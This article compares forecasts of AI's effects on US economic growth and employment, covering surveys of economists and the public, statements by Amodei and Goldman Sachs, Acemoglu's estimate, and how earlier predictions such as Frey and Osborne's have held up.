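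People's answers to questions about AI imply much faster growth than people predict when asked about growth directly. In one survey, the answers imply that GDP will be 8.6 percent above its path without AI, which means growth of about 3.6 percent a year over the five years to 2030. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4 percent a year for almost the same period. Part of the gap may be due to the surveys' different dates and samples. Karger and colleagues also showed people past growth rates, which may have anchored their forecasts, and few people can work out what their beliefs about AI imply for GDP.

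| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Prediction | Main stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | Under 0.07 points more productivity growth a year | AI profitably affects about 5% of tasks |
| Amodei | May 2025 | 1 to 5 years | Unemployment of 10–20% | AI can replace labour in general |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues, overall view | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | Growth of 2.5%; participation of 61.0%, then 58.3% | 14% chance of rapid progress; slow adoption |
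| The same economists, rapid AI | Oct 2025 to Feb 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | Growth of 3.3%, then 3.5%; participation of 59.3%, then 55.0% | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| US adults, through Korinek and colleagues' model | Aug 2026 | 2030 | GDP 8.6% higher; unemployment of 4.6% | AI does 40% of the work it can do, half of it alone |
| Goldman Sachs | Oct and Nov 2026 | 2027 and an undated transition | Growth of 2.4% in 2027; up to 9% of workers displaced in the end | No recession in 2027; displacement speeds up in downturns |
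| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Before 2028 | 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Forecasts of total employment mostly show moderate losses. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect US employment to be 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035 (*Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*). In an earlier round, they expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2 percent by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent (*Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow by about 3 percent over a similar period.

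Many of these forecasters have something to gain. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies raise money, as AI companies are doing on a huge scale. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause in AI development, and short timelines make that case more urgent. A foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on AI risk, paid for Karger and colleagues' survey. But these interests are a poor guide to what someone will predict. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, is much less worried about unemployment than Amodei.

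### The inputs behind the gaps

The growth forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms use it for, and how much it saves each time. The table makes Acemoglu's estimate and Korinek and colleagues' inputs comparable by using the approximate productivity formula from their model.

| | Work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | Productivity gain | Reached by | Share automated |
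|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 10 years | Not separated |
| Modest scenario | 4% | 18% | 0.7% | 2030 | 50% |
| Substantial scenario | 12% | 27% | 3.2% | 2030 | 75% |
| Median answers of US adults | 18% | 26% | 4.6% | 2030 | 47% |
| Extreme scenario | 30% | 48% | 14.4% | 2030 | 90% |

The gain in the extreme scenario is 20 times the gain in the modest one because three smaller differences multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI can do 2.5 times as much work, firms use it for three times as much of that work, and it saves 2.7 times as much on each piece. Forecasters who differ moderately on each input can therefore reach very different estimates.

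The economists' forecasts for rapid progress imply either small gains from AI or little new investment. They expect growth of 3.3 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent under slow progress, which would add about 6.5 percent to GDP over five years. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises about 2.7 times as much as productivity because firms build more computers and data centres. At that ratio, productivity under rapid progress would rise by only 2.4 percent. If people use AI in 24.2 percent of working hours, the formula gives a gain per use of 0.024 ÷ (0.6 × 0.242), or about 0.17, which means the same money buys 18 percent more work. Field experiments with much weaker models found gains of 15 to 30 percent. If firms invested nothing extra, the implied gain would be 0.45, the same as in the substantial scenario. The figures are medians of separate questions, so there may be no economist who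 holds all these views.

Lifland and colleagues forecast only the first input, what AI can do. If AI could do all cognitive work in 2028 but firms used it for only a tenth of what it could do, the share Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026, it would do about 6 percent of all work. That is half as much as in the substantial scenario. Such capable AI would probably spread faster, but managers, regulators and customers would still have to accept it.

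The share of AI use that automates work matters more for jobs than for growth. Amodei's idea of AI as a general substitute for labour implies a share close to the extreme scenario's 90 percent. McCrory instead describes AI as a technology that makes skilled workers more productive, and points out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database.

Amodei and the economists also disagree less than their unemployment figures suggest. Under rapid progress, the economists expected participation of 59.3 percent and unemployment of 6 percent in 2030, so about 55.7 percent of adults would have jobs. Under slow progress, they expected participation of 61.5 percent. If everyone who left the labour force because of rapid progress kept looking for work, unemployment would be (61.5 − 55.7) ÷ 61.5, or 9.4 percent, just below the bottom of Amodei's range. The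 economists assumed that many of these people would stop looking, and gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance.

In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) adds that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output would be used for. Berger expects painful changes within occupations over years or decades, but no lasting mass unemployment.

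### How earlier forecasts have turned out

The best-known older figure is Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. A statistical model then used those labels and nine measures of the skills each job required to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. The 47 percent is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70 percent.

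US payroll jobs grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, so nowhere near half of all jobs disappeared. But Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, perhaps within a decade or two, a period that runs to 2033. They did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in 2016 that only 9 percent of jobs were highly automatable, because people in the same occupation do different tasks, many of them hard to automate.

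Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and it has held up poorly for the jobs they rated safest. They gave software developers a 4 percent probability of automation and physicians less than 1 percent. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and outperforms generalist physicians on simulated diagnoses. Frey and Osborne gave both waiters and paralegals 94 percent. Many people still work as waiters. The paralegal estimate looks more plausible now than in 2013, although the technology that could automate paralegals' work is very different from what they had in mind.

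The earliest date in Amodei's 2025 forecast has passed without the rise in unemployment he predicted, but his five-year window runs until May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, the same as when he made the forecast, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. For unemployment to reach 10 percent by May 2030, roughly 10 million more people would have to be unemployed.

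His forecast for entry-level jobs is closer to coming true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a shortfall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI, which grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, short of the half he forecast, and AI may have caused only part of the shortfall.

In July 2026, McCrory reviewed 18 months of Anthropic's research and found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market as a whole. As in his earlier study with Massenkoff, unemployment had not worsened among workers exposed to AI, but hiring of young workers had weakened. He also predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

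Forecasters have sometimes expected AI to progress faster than it did, and sometimes slower. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. By November they thought AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for AI that could replace an AI company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but it means the latest date could easily move again.

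The economists may have underestimated how far the labour share and labour force participation will fall by 2030, although both could still recover. They expected the labour share to fall to 54.3 percent, but the official figure (which may use a different definition) was already 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Participation fell from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, more than a third of the drop they expected by 2030. Ageing also lowers participation, so this drop does not show that AI is advancing faster than they expected.

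McCrory's prediction can be checked in July 2027, and Lifland and colleagues' prediction at the end of that year. The 2027 figures will also show whether Goldman Sachs's forecast of 2.4 percent growth with few layoffs was right. A recession before then would be the first test of Briggs's argument that companies automate most when sales are falling.
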